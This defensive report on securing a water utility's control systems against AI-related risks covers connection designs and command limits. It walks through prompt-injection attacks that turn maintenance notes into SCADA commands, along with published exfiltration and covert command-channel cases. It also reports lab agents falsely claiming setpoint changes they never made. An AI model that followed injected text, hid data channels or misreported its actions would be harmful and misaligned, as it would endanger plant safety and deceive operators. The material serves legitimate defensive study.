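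None of these attacks went through an AI tool that the victim had installed. The number of such attacks worldwide is unknown, and it would be wrong to assume it is zero, because they could easily go unrecognised. A command from a hijacked desktop agent appears in the logs under the engineer's name, and injected text leaves no malware behind. The case for securing the operator's own AI tools therefore rests on how those tools work and on incidents outside OT. Monterrey and the Siemens campaign are evidence of the attackers' skills, which they could use against an AI tool if they found one.

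### How much AI adds

Security specialists disagree about what AI changes. Dragos, which takes the more cautious view, writes that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems and that it has not observed autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in real intrusions. The cases above involve old weaknesses. The Siemens campaign looks for exposed controllers with poor authentication, and Booz Allen's models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done.

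Attacks with physical effects are also rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, a vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Pogorelec reports that in the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Forescout cites attacks on exposed PLCs at US water facilities as proof that attackers don't need sophisticated methods.

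Forescout's own experiment shows how much harder the sophisticated route is. Its researchers had a working attack on one model of PLC and used AI to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer, without source code. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in API fees. A specialist had to steer the AI out of dead ends throughout. Forescout concedes that the specialist, working alone, could arguably have done the initial job faster, more cheaply and without destroying the controller.

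The five agencies put more weight on speed and skill. They write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to develop working attack scripts for industrial systems. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports a similar opinion among security experts. OT used to put many hackers off because it took so much specialist knowledge, but AI can now supply some of it, as the Monterrey case illustrates.

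Speed matters most where the defence depends on people. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes research in which a security team needed 45 minutes to get from the first alert to an incident commander's approval, while the AI attacker took over the whole domain in six minutes. The research was for one of Booz Allen's own products, but a small utility would hardly be faster. The fictional utility has only one security engineer, who is not available around the clock.

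Some of the evidence for caution is becoming dated. Forescout's researchers finished their exploit with Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have appeared since. Claude Opus 5, a later model, leads Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, which scores models on attacks against IT networks, and gained full administrative control in every attempt across both test scenarios. The index grew out of a test of 18 American and Chinese models described in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) and is separate from the factory experiment. In the index's latest update, the best Chinese score for carrying out attacks rose from 47 to 70, against 86 for the best American model. The hard part of Forescout's exercise may soon become easier. Once the AI had solved it, two more working versions took only 12 minutes.

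Defenders can use the same speed. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) tested an AI system called ALOHA on a simulated water treatment plant. Researchers used it to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps so they could prepare the plant's defences. This took three hours, while most systems would typically have taken weeks. A utility with no security staff to run such a tool would gain little from it.

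Both sides have a point, because a plant's weaknesses largely decide whether an attack works, while AI changes how many people can attempt one and how fast they move. This makes ordinary fixes more urgent for owners. Taking a controller off the internet or replacing a default password stops attackers whether or not they use AI. Controls that depend on someone reading an alert within the hour have lost much of their value. Obscurity has lost even more of its value, since a model can read the manual for an unusual device in seconds.

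### Rating a path

Forescout recommends setting priorities by how easily an attacker can reach a device, how exploitable it is and what an attack would do to the process. Many companies would mark each of these high, medium or low. Estimating rough numbers takes more work, but it requires the owner to state what each control should achieve.

The fictional utility's engineer applies this to the proposal to let the pump assistant read maintenance notes. For an attack to harm the plant, someone must insert an instruction in the notes, the assistant must follow it, an operator must accept the resulting setpoint, and the PLC's own limits must fail to block that setpoint. All four inputs below are invented, and no public data would let a utility estimate them with any confidence.

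| Step | Invented input | Running result per year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts an injection | 0.2 a year | 0.2 | 5 years |
| The assistant complies | 0.3 | 0.06 | 17 years |
| Approval misses it | 0.1 | 0.006 | 170 years |
| Controller limits fail | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |

The first input is a frequency and the other three are probabilities. The engineer should estimate each probability given that the earlier steps have already happened. The 0.1, for instance, should be the chance that an operator misses a harmful proposal from an assistant that an attacker is already influencing. Using the operators' ordinary error rate instead means assuming that the steps are independent, which they probably aren't.

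One reason is that the assistant writes the explanation that the operator reads. If injected text can make the model propose a harmful setpoint, it can also make the model give a convincing reason for it, such as a valve repair that never took place. Approval and controller limits also tend to catch the same mistakes. An operator will probably notice a setpoint at three times normal pressure, but the PLC would have refused it anyway. A moderately wrong value is more likely to get past both. An attacker who has seen leaked PLC programs would know the exact limits and could stay just inside them.

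Suppose that, for a carefully written attack, approval misses half of the harmful proposals and the limits fail to prevent harm in 40% of those cases (these figures are also invented). The expected frequency of harm is then 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.012 a year, or about once in 83 years. This is 40 times the first result, although the frequency of attempts and the model's behaviour are the same.

The engineer must also define "attempt" by deciding whether 0.2 counts single notes or whole campaigns. A model's answers vary, so an attacker who fails once can reword the note and try again. If each try has a 0.3 chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If 0.2 counts campaigns, 0.3 is therefore far too low for a persistent attacker.

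Small errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the four were three times too low, the true rate would be 81 times higher, at about 0.024 a year. The estimate of "once in 3,300 years" is therefore too uncertain to quote to a board as a forecast. Even if it were right, 1,000 utilities with the same setup would together expect such an event about every three years.

The method is better for comparing paths, because a missing control shows clearly in the result. The desktop agent on the engineering laptop acts without approval, so the approval factor drops out and the result is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.003 a year, ten times the pump assistant's. The engineer's session can also load new programs onto the PLCs, so an attacker who controlled the agent could remove the limits before sending the command. In the worst case, this raises the last factor from 0.05 to 1 and the result to 0.06 a year,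 200 times the pump assistant's. The exact ratio means little, but the inputs would have to be very different to reverse the order.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of AI-equipped attackers. If they made injection attempts five times as common, the pump assistant's result would rise from 0.0003 to 0.0015. Losing the approval step, with no increase in attempts, would raise it to 0.003. On these invented numbers, the missing control matters more than the extra attempts, and a utility can choose its controls but not how many people attack it.

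Rating an attack path also means weighing its probability against its effect. A moderately wrong setpoint at one pumping station may waste electricity for a night, while the same change at all 40 could leave the town without water. Leaked drawings do no immediate damage, but they can help an attacker for decades.

The engineer put the desktop agent at the top of the list and asked the engineering manager to remove its access to the SCADA system that week. The engineer ranked the SCADA server's direct route to the internet second, despite having no figure for it. A compromised vendor or malware could use that route, and the server could command every pump. The maintenance notes had to wait until somebody tested how the assistant handled hostile text.

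## Controlling AI connections that leave the plant network

The SCADA server's direct route to the internet is second on the engineer's list, but closing it would also stop the vendor's daily licence check. Similarly, the pump assistant is useless without its connection to the provider's model. For each connection, the engineer has to decide whether the plant needs it, what path it should take, and what may come back through it.

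### One question to the pump assistant

The assistant's thin program runs on a workstation in the control room. One night an operator asks it why the pressure at station 17 has fallen. The program adds the last 24 hours of pressure readings from the historian, one a minute at 40 bytes each, or about 58 kilobytes in all. It then calls the model:

1. The workstation opens a connection to a relay server in the DMZ. The inner firewall lets it through because the workstation, the relay and the port are on its approved list.
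2. The relay opens a second connection, through the outer firewall, to the company's web proxy.
3. The proxy finds the AI provider's name on its own list of permitted destinations and opens a third connection across the internet.
4. The program on the workstation and the provider's server agree on encryption keys. From then on, the relay and the proxy pass along data that neither can read.
5. The program sends the question, the readings and its API key, which tells the provider whose account to charge.
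6. The model writes a reply, which returns over the same three connections and appears on the operator's screen.

A single encrypted session runs from the workstation through the DMZ relay to the provider, and the relay can't inspect any of it. The utility's network diagram shows three separate connections, so the arrangement seems to follow the rule that nothing runs straight across the DMZ.

Neither firewall needs a rule for the reply. Most firewalls are stateful, which means they track each connection and automatically let in the reply to a permitted request. Engineers often call a connection that the plant side opens "outbound only", even though data also comes back through it. The reply contains whatever the model wrote, possibly after reading a stranger's web page or document. It may also contain a request to run a function, which an agent's software would then carry out. An attacker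 who controls the provider's server or the text the model reads can therefore get content into the control room without opening a connection to it.

Opening connections from the inside is still worthwhile. The UK NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with CISA, the FBI and five other national agencies, asks owners to start every connection from within the OT network so that no port has to stay open to outsiders. An attacker who scans the internet for controllers, as in the Siemens campaign, then has nothing to connect to. The replies that come back over these outbound connections need a separate control.

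Encryption makes that control harder to build because the proxy can't distinguish a pressure reading from a control program, or advice from a command. If the utility has the proxy decrypt the traffic, anyone who takes over the proxy can read and alter everything that passes through it, which makes it an attractive target. NCSC therefore wants any device that handles decrypted traffic to be fully trusted. To inspect traffic from ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps, a company must also add its own certificates to the apps' lists of accepted certificates on every managed device, according to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*.

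### One address, many accounts

The proxy's list of permitted destinations also usually can't distinguish between accounts at the same AI provider. All of a provider's customers normally call the same address, and only the API key, inside the encrypted request, identifies the account. A rule that lets the pump assistant reach the provider also lets malware on the same workstation reach it with an attacker's key. Data sent that way ends up in the attacker's account, and the proxy logs it as an ordinary connection to an approved AI service.

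Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the problem on Anthropic's Claude. Claude can run code in a closed-off computing environment (a sandbox), which by default could reach only a short list of addresses, mostly sites that distribute software packages. *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's account on Embrace The Red, notes that the first entry on the list was Anthropic's API. SecurityWeek reports that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude save the user's data to a file and upload it with a key that the attacker supplied. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, and SC Media quotes Rehberger as saying that an attacker could send several. The size limit would therefore not prevent the theft of a larger set of engineering files.

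The security company PromptArmor later found the same gap in Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files in a folder the user chooses. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes the finding as a creative workaround for a list meant to stop this sort of theft. In both cases, researchers demonstrated the theft on office-type data, but the weakness is in how the list works, so a plant firewall that permits the same address has it too.

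Providers offer a partial fix in which the company's proxy adds a line to each request naming the permitted organisations, and the provider refuses requests from any other account. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* states that its version covers the website, the desktop app and API keys. The proxy must decrypt the traffic, so the company has to accept the risk of a proxy that can read everything. The restriction also protects only traffic that goes through the proxy. For the government edition of Claude, Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions* states that no restriction applies if the line is missing. Rehberger's upload started in a sandbox on Anthropic's own servers, so a customer's proxy could not have added the line.

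OpenAI's equivalent is narrower. OpenAI tells companies to add the line only to requests for the ChatGPT website, so it doesn't cover programs that call OpenAI's API at a different address. Companies also have to separately block the use of ChatGPT without logging in.

### AI services as hidden channels

Attackers have used an AI provider's address as cover in an intrusion. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes an incident that the company's response team investigated in July 2025, several months after the attackers got in. The team found a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting remote control, and named it SesameOp. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, using a service meant for building custom assistants. The backdoor collected the commands, ran them and left the encrypted results in the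 same place.

OpenAI reviewed the account, found only a few API calls and no use of its models, and disabled the account and the key. Microsoft stresses that the attackers did not exploit a flaw or misconfiguration in OpenAI's service. They only needed a network whose computers could reach OpenAI, so even a company with no AI tools of its own could have been a victim. OpenAI planned to retire the service in August 2026, but an attacker could do much the same with any online service that stores data for its customers.

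Disabling the account worked in that case, but Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) demonstrates a channel that needs no account or key. Some AI assistants can open web pages for anyone who visits their site. The researchers wrote a test program that asked xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a page the researchers controlled. Data from the test computer went out as part of the request for the page, and a command came back in the summary. At the corporate firewall, the traffic looked like somebody using a chatbot. The researchers reported the method to both providers. According to Check Point's *Using AI for Covert Command and Control Channels*, the company had not seen the method in active campaigns.

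An attacker may not need malware if the victim already has an AI assistant with access to its documents. Aim Security found in early 2025 that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data from a user's files and messages without the user clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, describes the steps. The email contained instructions for the model. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question, the instructions led it to put private data into the address of an image. The image loaded automatically, which sent the data out through a Microsoft address that the security policy already trusted. Copilot's filters for injected instructions and suspicious links both failed.

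Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no attack on customers. EchoLeak affected an office product, but an office assistant may have access to plant drawings, as the one at the fictional utility does.

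In a related case, ShadowLeak, the stolen data did not pass through the victim's network. Researchers connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which browses the web to answer long questions, to a Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions made the tool search for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the victim's logs might contain no trace of the request, because it came from OpenAI's servers. A plant firewall can't stop this kind of theft once the AI provider holds the data.

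SesameOp is the only real attack among these cases, and none of the published accounts mentions OT. The cases may still be a concern in a plant because none of the mechanisms depends on what the computer is used for. A SCADA server that can reach an AI provider could carry a channel like SesameOp's, as an office computer did.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses a "lethal trifecta" to identify systems open to the kind of theft that EchoLeak made possible: they have access to private data, read text from potential attackers and have some way to send data out. The pump assistant already has private data, and reading the maintenance notes would add text from outsiders. If the utility goes ahead with that plan, it should block the assistant from opening web pages or loading images from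 outside addresses. An attacker could still distort the assistant's advice, but would find it much harder to get data out.

### What traffic volume can reveal

The volume of data can reveal a theft even when the content is unreadable, as it did with the alarm summaries. The historian receives 2,000 measurements a minute at 40 bytes each, or about 115 megabytes a day. If the utility copies all of it to the corporate side, the flow is very steady because the sensors report at the same rate day and night.

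| Traffic on top of the normal copy | Extra per day | Compared with the normal 115 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MB of engineering files, sent in one day | 300 MB | 260% |
| The same files, spread over 30 days | 10 MB | 8.7% |
| Hidden commands | 4 KB | 0.0035% |

Anyone looking at a daily total would notice the amount in the first row, but might mistake the second for a new group of sensors. The third is too small to notice, since the historian receives four kilobytes every three seconds, and setting up one encrypted connection can take about as much. Commands to malware arrive in the replies, so the relevant comparison for them is with incoming traffic, not the 115 megabytes going out. But replies are no easier to check by volume. If operators ask 100 questions a day and each reply is two kilobytes, four kilobytes of commands adds 2% to the incoming total, which is less than a night shift would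 add by asking more questions than usual.

A daily limit helps only against an attacker who sends data out quickly. If the firewall cuts the connection at 150 megabytes a day, about 35 megabytes above the normal flow, an attacker can stay under the limit and still send out 300 megabytes in nine days.

Sending less data makes the limit far more useful. The pump assistant doesn't need every reading from every sensor. A 200-byte summary for each of the 40 pumping stations every 15 minutes would total 0.77 megabytes a day. With a limit of one megabyte, the same theft would take about three and a half years. The assistant would lose some detail and might miss a pressure drop that lasted only a minute, so the operations manager would have to agree to the change. The hidden commands would still fit under the limit, so to stop them the utility has to restrict what can come back or remove the return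 path.

### Pushing data out instead of letting the AI in

The simplest way to connect a cloud AI service to a historian is to give the service a login and let it pull the data it needs. This requires a permanent way into the plant, which anyone who breaks into the provider can also use. In a push-based design, a server in the plant sends chosen data out on a schedule and the AI service reads the copy, so the service has no login to the plant and cannot open a connection to it. With a broker, an intermediate server receives requests from one side and makes its own requests to the other, so the two sides never connect directly.

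In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners prefer push-based or brokered designs and recommend sending only the features or summaries the AI requires. Where data must cross to the business network, they suggest one-way transfer and an audited staging buffer, a holding area that keeps a record of what passes through. They aim to keep the AI system from becoming "a persistent attack path into OT". Any new connection should also go through the existing DMZ, which rules out arrangements like the SCADA server's direct route.

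In the connectivity principles, NCSC and its partners recommend building this by copying the OT historian to a second one in the DMZ over a one-way link. Office systems then query the second historian through an interface that checks who is asking. The industrial protocols that controllers use should stay inside the plant. The principles came out on January 21, 2026, and their recommendations are "goals rather than minimum requirements", according to the notice from New Zealand's NCSC, *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026).

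The third document is *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA co-wrote with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI and published on April 29, 2026. Under zero trust, no user or machine gets access merely because it is inside the network, and defenders assume that an intruder may already be inside. The guide warns against applying the office version wholesale, because a control that locks out an operator during an emergency could be more dangerous than the intruder. Like the other two documents, it recommends that OT systems mostly push data out and accept as few inbound connections as possible.

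The guide has no section on AI, but it does cover malware-detection software, which, like AI assistants, increasingly depends on a connection to its vendor's cloud. CISA recommends a staging server in the DMZ that downloads the software's updates and passes them on, so that the protected machines never connect to the cloud directly. The same arrangement would suit an AI product that needs regular updates, but it wouldn't be enough for a cloud assistant, which has to contact the cloud to answer each question.

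The guide also calls for encryption on data entering or leaving the control network. A broker lets the utility encrypt this traffic and still inspect it. The workstation encrypts its request to the broker, which decrypts and checks it, then encrypts a new request to the provider. The data stays encrypted in transit, and the utility doesn't have to make any program accept a substitute certificate. It does have to protect the broker, because all the traffic passing through is readable there.

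None of these documents is binding, but regulators in some sectors set the permitted connections, for example through the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the North American power grid.

### Zones and conduits

A plant owner can plan these connections using IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones. Data may pass between zones only through defined paths, called conduits, each with its own controls. The Purdue model has no level for an AI provider's servers, but under IEC 62443 the owner can treat them as a low-trust zone outside the company.

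At the fictional utility, the PLCs and the SCADA server form one zone, the historian a second, the DMZ a third and the office network a fourth. The engineer also gives each outside supplier its own zone. For every conduit, the engineer writes down which side opens the connection, what data may go each way, and who can shut it off. The pump assistant's conduit is easy to describe, but the only record of the one for the alarm summaries is a firewall rule labelled "licence".

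The standards also give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4, based on the attacker it should withstand. Level 2 is meant for attackers with general skills and few resources, and level 3 for those with moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial systems. AI makes this distinction less clear, as the Monterrey attack showed. An owner who chose level 2 because few local criminals understand PLCs should probably reconsider.

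NCSC suggests a written business case for each connection, which should state, among other things, whether the connection makes the plant depend on an outside service. This dependence is easy to overlook with AI, because a utility may start using an assistant for convenience and find two years later that its night-shift operators no longer remember how to set the pumps without it.

### Five designs compared

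The designs below differ mainly in what can return to the plant. A company can use different ones for different tools.

| Design | What it blocks | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI connection | AI traffic to and from the plant network | The benefits of AI; staff may look for workarounds | USB sticks, visiting laptops, chatbots on personal phones |
| One-way copy to the corporate side | Replies, commands and malware coming back over that link | A second historian, perhaps special hardware; answers only on office computers | Theft of the copied data; bad advice that an operator types in |
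| Broker in the DMZ | Other accounts, other destinations, replies in the wrong form | Software that somebody must write, update and watch | Harmful values in the right form; takeover of the broker |
| Model hosted on site | Traffic to an AI provider; outages at the provider | Servers and staff time; usually a weaker model | Injected text; malicious updates; misuse of the model's own access |
| Direct cloud access | Connections that outsiders try to open | Little to set up | Theft, hidden channels, other accounts, harmful replies |

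Having no AI connection gives the strongest protection against the paths in this section, and it may be the best choice for a small plant with little use for AI. Attackers could still reach the plant, though. CISA's zero trust guide notes that people can bridge an air gap (the complete separation of two networks) and treats removable media as a significant route for attackers.

Tools that only read data keep most of their benefit when they work from a one-way copy. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the plant side, a receiver on the other, and no physical path back. Ordinary network connections need constant acknowledgements from the receiver, so software on each side has to simulate the missing replies. The receiver also can't request lost data again, so the sender typically repeats everything or adds error correction. The extra traffic would be no burden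 for the utility, whose 115 megabytes a day average only 1.3 kilobytes a second. A firewall rule can also enforce one-way traffic and costs less, but a mistake in its settings could reopen the return path, which can't happen with a diode.

NCSC says that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. If malware put stolen drawings in the outgoing queue, they would pass through the diode as easily as pressure readings. A diode can also help in an emergency, since a site that has cut its other outside connections may still be able to send readings out through it.

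An API call can't work through a single diode because the reply has no way back. Some designers add a second diode in the opposite direction, with software on the plant side to match replies to requests. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern", a common solution that tends to cause more trouble than it solves. The two diodes recreate a two-way connection, and the plant again depends on ordinary software to handle outside content safely. For high-risk sites that need two-way traffic, NCSC describes more elaborate systems in which hardware checks the structure of incoming data before any software in the plant reads it.

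A broker suits tools that must return something to the plant. It can also solve the account problem without the provider's help. The broker adds the utility's API key to every request, and the firewall stops all other machines in the plant from reaching the provider. Malware on a workstation could still send data through the broker, but the data would go to the utility's account, where the attacker can't collect it. The utility also has to turn off web browsing for that account, or the model could send the data to an attacker's site, as Grok and Copilot did for Check Point's researchers.

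The broker should check each reply against a schema, a fixed description of a valid message, and discard any that don't match. NCSC recommends this "known good" approach at important boundaries, and advises decoding any content packed inside a field before checking it. For the pump assistant, a valid reply could be a station number from 1 to 40 and a pressure from 3.0 to 6.0 bar in steps of 0.1. That allows 40 × 31 = 1,240 different replies, so each can carry about ten bits of hidden information. Sending a hidden four-kilobyte command would take more than 3,000 replies, or about a month at one reply every 15 minutes.

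The operators, however, want to know why the assistant proposes a setpoint, and a schema can't check whether the explanation is true. If the broker also lets through 500 characters of free text, the same hidden command fits into eight replies. The utility can reduce the risk by accepting only plain text without links and preventing programs from treating the text as instructions. Malware already on the workstation could still read a coded message in the text. The schema would also accept a setpoint of 5.8 bar even if the right value that night were 4.2 bar.

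The main drawback of brokers for small companies is maintenance. Someone has to update the schema when the assistant changes and patch the server when its software has a flaw. The broker is also an obvious target for intruders, and a neglected one with connections to both networks may be worse than none.

Hosting the model on site eliminates outbound traffic to AI APIs and the dependence on an internet connection. The utility has to buy a server that can run the model, and models that fit on such a server are usually weaker than the best cloud models. New versions still have to come in from outside, preferably through a staging server where someone can check them first. A local model can follow instructions hidden in a maintenance note just as a cloud model can. People may also trust a local model more because it is theirs, and give it a login they would not give a cloud service.

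Direct cloud access is the cheapest option to set up, which is probably why the alarm summaries use it. It can be acceptable for an office assistant that holds no plant data, provided the provider's account restriction is on. For a server that can command PLCs, the possible loss far outweighs the saving.

### What the utility changed

The engineer moved the pump assistant to an office computer in the control room, where it reads a second historian in the DMZ, a one-way copy of the original. The engineer also deleted the assistant's login to the original. The change inconvenienced the operators less than they had feared, because they already typed accepted setpoints into the SCADA screen by hand and the assistant didn't need to send anything back electronically. For now, a firewall rule keeps the data flowing one way, and the utility has asked for a data diode in next year's budget.

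The alarm summaries would have needed a broker because they took live data from the SCADA server and sent text back to the operators' screens. The utility had one security engineer and couldn't maintain a broker properly, so it turned the feature off.

The remaining connection was the licence check. The engineer deleted the old firewall rule and sent the check through the relay in the DMZ, to the vendor's address only. NCSC advises enabling connections only when someone needs them, so this one now opens for ten minutes a day and closes after transferring 100 kilobytes, of which the check uses about 20. If another update turned the alarm summaries back on, the first 200-kilobyte alarm list would hit the limit and alert the engineer. A compromised vendor could still send a few kilobytes of commands in the reply, so the engineer has asked for a licence file that staff can load by hand once a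 year.

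## Limiting the commands an AI assistant can issue

Since its move to the office computer, the pump assistant has been unable to send anything to the plant. It proposes about 200 setpoints a day, five for each pumping station, and the operators type the ones they accept into the SCADA screen. At 15 seconds each, typing could take 50 minutes a day, so the operations manager would like an "Accept" button. The button would need a connection to the SCADA system and an account that can change setpoints, which would give the assistant write access. The engineer has to judge what a manipulated or mistaken model could do with that access.

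### From a maintenance note to a pump

Much depends on how the vendor builds the button. Suppose the vendor gives the model a function that changes setpoints, and the prompt tells the model to call it only after the operator clicks. Suppose the assistant can also read the maintenance notes by then. An attack could run like this:

1. Somebody with a contractor's account saves a note about a valve repair. Part of the note is addressed to the AI model.
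2. Days later, an operator asks the assistant why the pressure at station 17 is low.
3. The model requests the station's recent notes, and the application adds them to the prompt.
4. The model follows the instruction in the note. Its next output is a request to run the function that changes a setpoint.
5. The application checks that the function exists and that the inputs have the right format, then runs it with the assistant's own login.
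6. The SCADA system receives a valid command from an authorised account and passes it to the PLC.
7. The model answers the operator's question, and the answer may not mention the new setpoint.

The contractor can use the note to change setpoints without breaking into the SCADA system, because the assistant's account has permission to change them even though the contractor's does not. The instruction to wait for a click gives little protection because it is only text in the same prompt as the note.

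Logs, repair tickets and suppliers' manuals can also carry hostile instructions. Logs often record text that outsiders typed, such as user names. If an assistant has one function that fetches web pages and another that operates pumps, the author of a web page may be able to operate the pumps by putting instructions in it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a paper on injection attacks against AI-written compliance documents, distinguishes passive methods, where the model retrieves the hostile text, active methods, where the attacker sends it, for instance by email, and methods where the attacker tricks a user into pasting it in.

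*NetInjectBench* (2026) tested three models as agents that manage computer networks, with instructions planted in the operational records they read. Without defences, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 trials. Safety instructions in the prompt cut this to 25.6%, and a second model pass that removed suspicious text cut it to 10%. A fixed program that refused any action without authorisation from a trusted source let no unsafe action through. That result assumes an attacker can't forge the authorisation, so a plant would have to keep its approval records somewhere the assistant and the contractors can't write to.

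An agent hit by prompt injection may still complete its legitimate task. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), agents completed both the legitimate task and the attacker's in 12.5% of all runs. In those runs, checking only that the legitimate task was finished would have missed the attack. The utility therefore cannot use a correct answer about station 17 to rule out other actions by the assistant.

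An attack can also cause harm by preventing a necessary action. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested AI security assistants that read logs, and some planted log entries made the assistants recommend no action on a confirmed attack. Across all tasks, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with a plain prompt and 11.8% with the best prompt-based defence. Success rates vary too much between tests for a plant to use them as estimates, but in both studies a sizeable share of attacks still succeeded against defences that relied on a model's judgement.

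### The WinCC demonstration

In July 2025, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet tried the same kind of attack on a SCADA connection (*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, 2025). The test used an open-source MCP server from GitHub that links an AI application, such as Claude's desktop app, to Siemens WinCC V8, a SCADA system. The server could read and write WinCC's tags, the named values that represent things like a pump's state. The researcher built a simple mock-up of WinCC, connected the server to it and hid instructions in the text the model would read. The model then operated the mock-up without the user asking it to.

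In a follow-up that November, veganmosfet (2025) wrote a small agent with its own functions for fetching web pages and reading files, and connected it to a SCADA application through MCP. A pump switched on after the agent read a web page, and every model tested failed.

Both tests used mock-ups, with no real PLC that could reject a value and no operator watching the process. The November agent was also deliberately simple so that small models could run it, and a commercial product may have better defences. The demonstrations are good evidence that text from a stranger can become a SCADA command when ordinary parts are connected in the ordinary way. They can't show how often the attack would succeed at a working plant, or whether it would do any damage.

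AI models can be fooled even when they are given the role of a trained operator. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a simulated nuclear control room staffed by language models, attacks that faked authority succeeded 37.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Agents on control tasks

An agent can also issue a bad command when nobody is attacking it. In simpler tests, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, found that a controller based on a language model performed about as well as PID control, the standard feedback formula in industrial controllers. But the controller needed a loop that checked its plans and sent invalid ones back for correction.

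In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave agents write access to a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that dries and cools air for a test chamber. The agents had to raise either the humidity or the temperature into a target band. Each run allowed changes to only one setpoint, and the researchers did not tell the agent which one, so it had to learn this from refused commands. The agents succeeded in 12 of 14 runs.

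Every command went through a fixed program, which refused 25 of the 61 it received. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a setpoint the agent was not allowed to change in that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one would have changed the setpoint too much in a single step. Most of those fifteen made engineering sense, since eleven were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the permitted one. An agent that understands a plant will try to change whatever is connected to its goal, so better knowledge does not remove the need for limits.

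The agents' reports were much less reliable than their control. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. Joo and Kim conclude that the checking program's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

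Even a genuine read-back confirms only that the controller stored the new value. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can attack real PLCs connected to simulated processes, applies a stricter standard by requiring the process itself to stay in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

Faults are a harder test than normal operation. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column under 20 fault scenarios, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. An agent could change setpoints, adjust the feed rate or start a spare pump. The study compared several ways of checking the agent's commands and counted how often the plant stopped. In the first column of results, the agent could act again every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other two columns, it acted only on new events.

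| Check on the agent's commands | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, new events only | Llama 3.2 3B, new events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent at all | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Format and permitted range only | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model, as a judge | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
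| Fixed rules plus simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Every version of the agent did better than no agent, which is an argument for giving one some control. But the baseline had no human operator either, so the test can't show that an agent does better than a person. The model acting as judge worsened the results in two of the three columns. It approved some commands that led to a stop and rejected others that might have helped. The fixed rules did best or joint best in all three columns, but with another model, Qwen3 8B, they led to eight stops, compared with seven with no such check.

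The researchers ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. They also used small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. The simulation check had an unrealistic advantage because it used an exact copy of the simulated plant.

A command can be within its permitted range and still do harm. In the leaking-drum scenario, the unchecked agent lowered the setpoint for the drum's level to a value within the permitted range, which drew even more liquid out of the drum. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes with no agent.

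### Six limits and how they fail

The utility can limit its assistant at six points. The table lists them roughly in order, from the limit that most restricts what the model can use to the one that depends most on people's attention.

| Limit | What it stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No write access | Every command from the tool | The account has more permissions than anyone realised |
| Proposals only | Commands that no person enters | Staff follow bad advice or mistype a value |
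| Short list of commands, with ranges and rate limits | Other functions, extreme values, sudden or repeated changes | A permitted value is wrong at that moment |
| Checks in the PLC | Forbidden values from any source | The limits are too loose, or an intruder rewrites the program |
| Independent safety system | The accidents its designers planned for | An unforeseen hazard, a stuck valve, an attack on the system itself |
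| Human approval | Mistakes that only somebody who knows the situation would notice | Haste, fatigue, a convincing false explanation |

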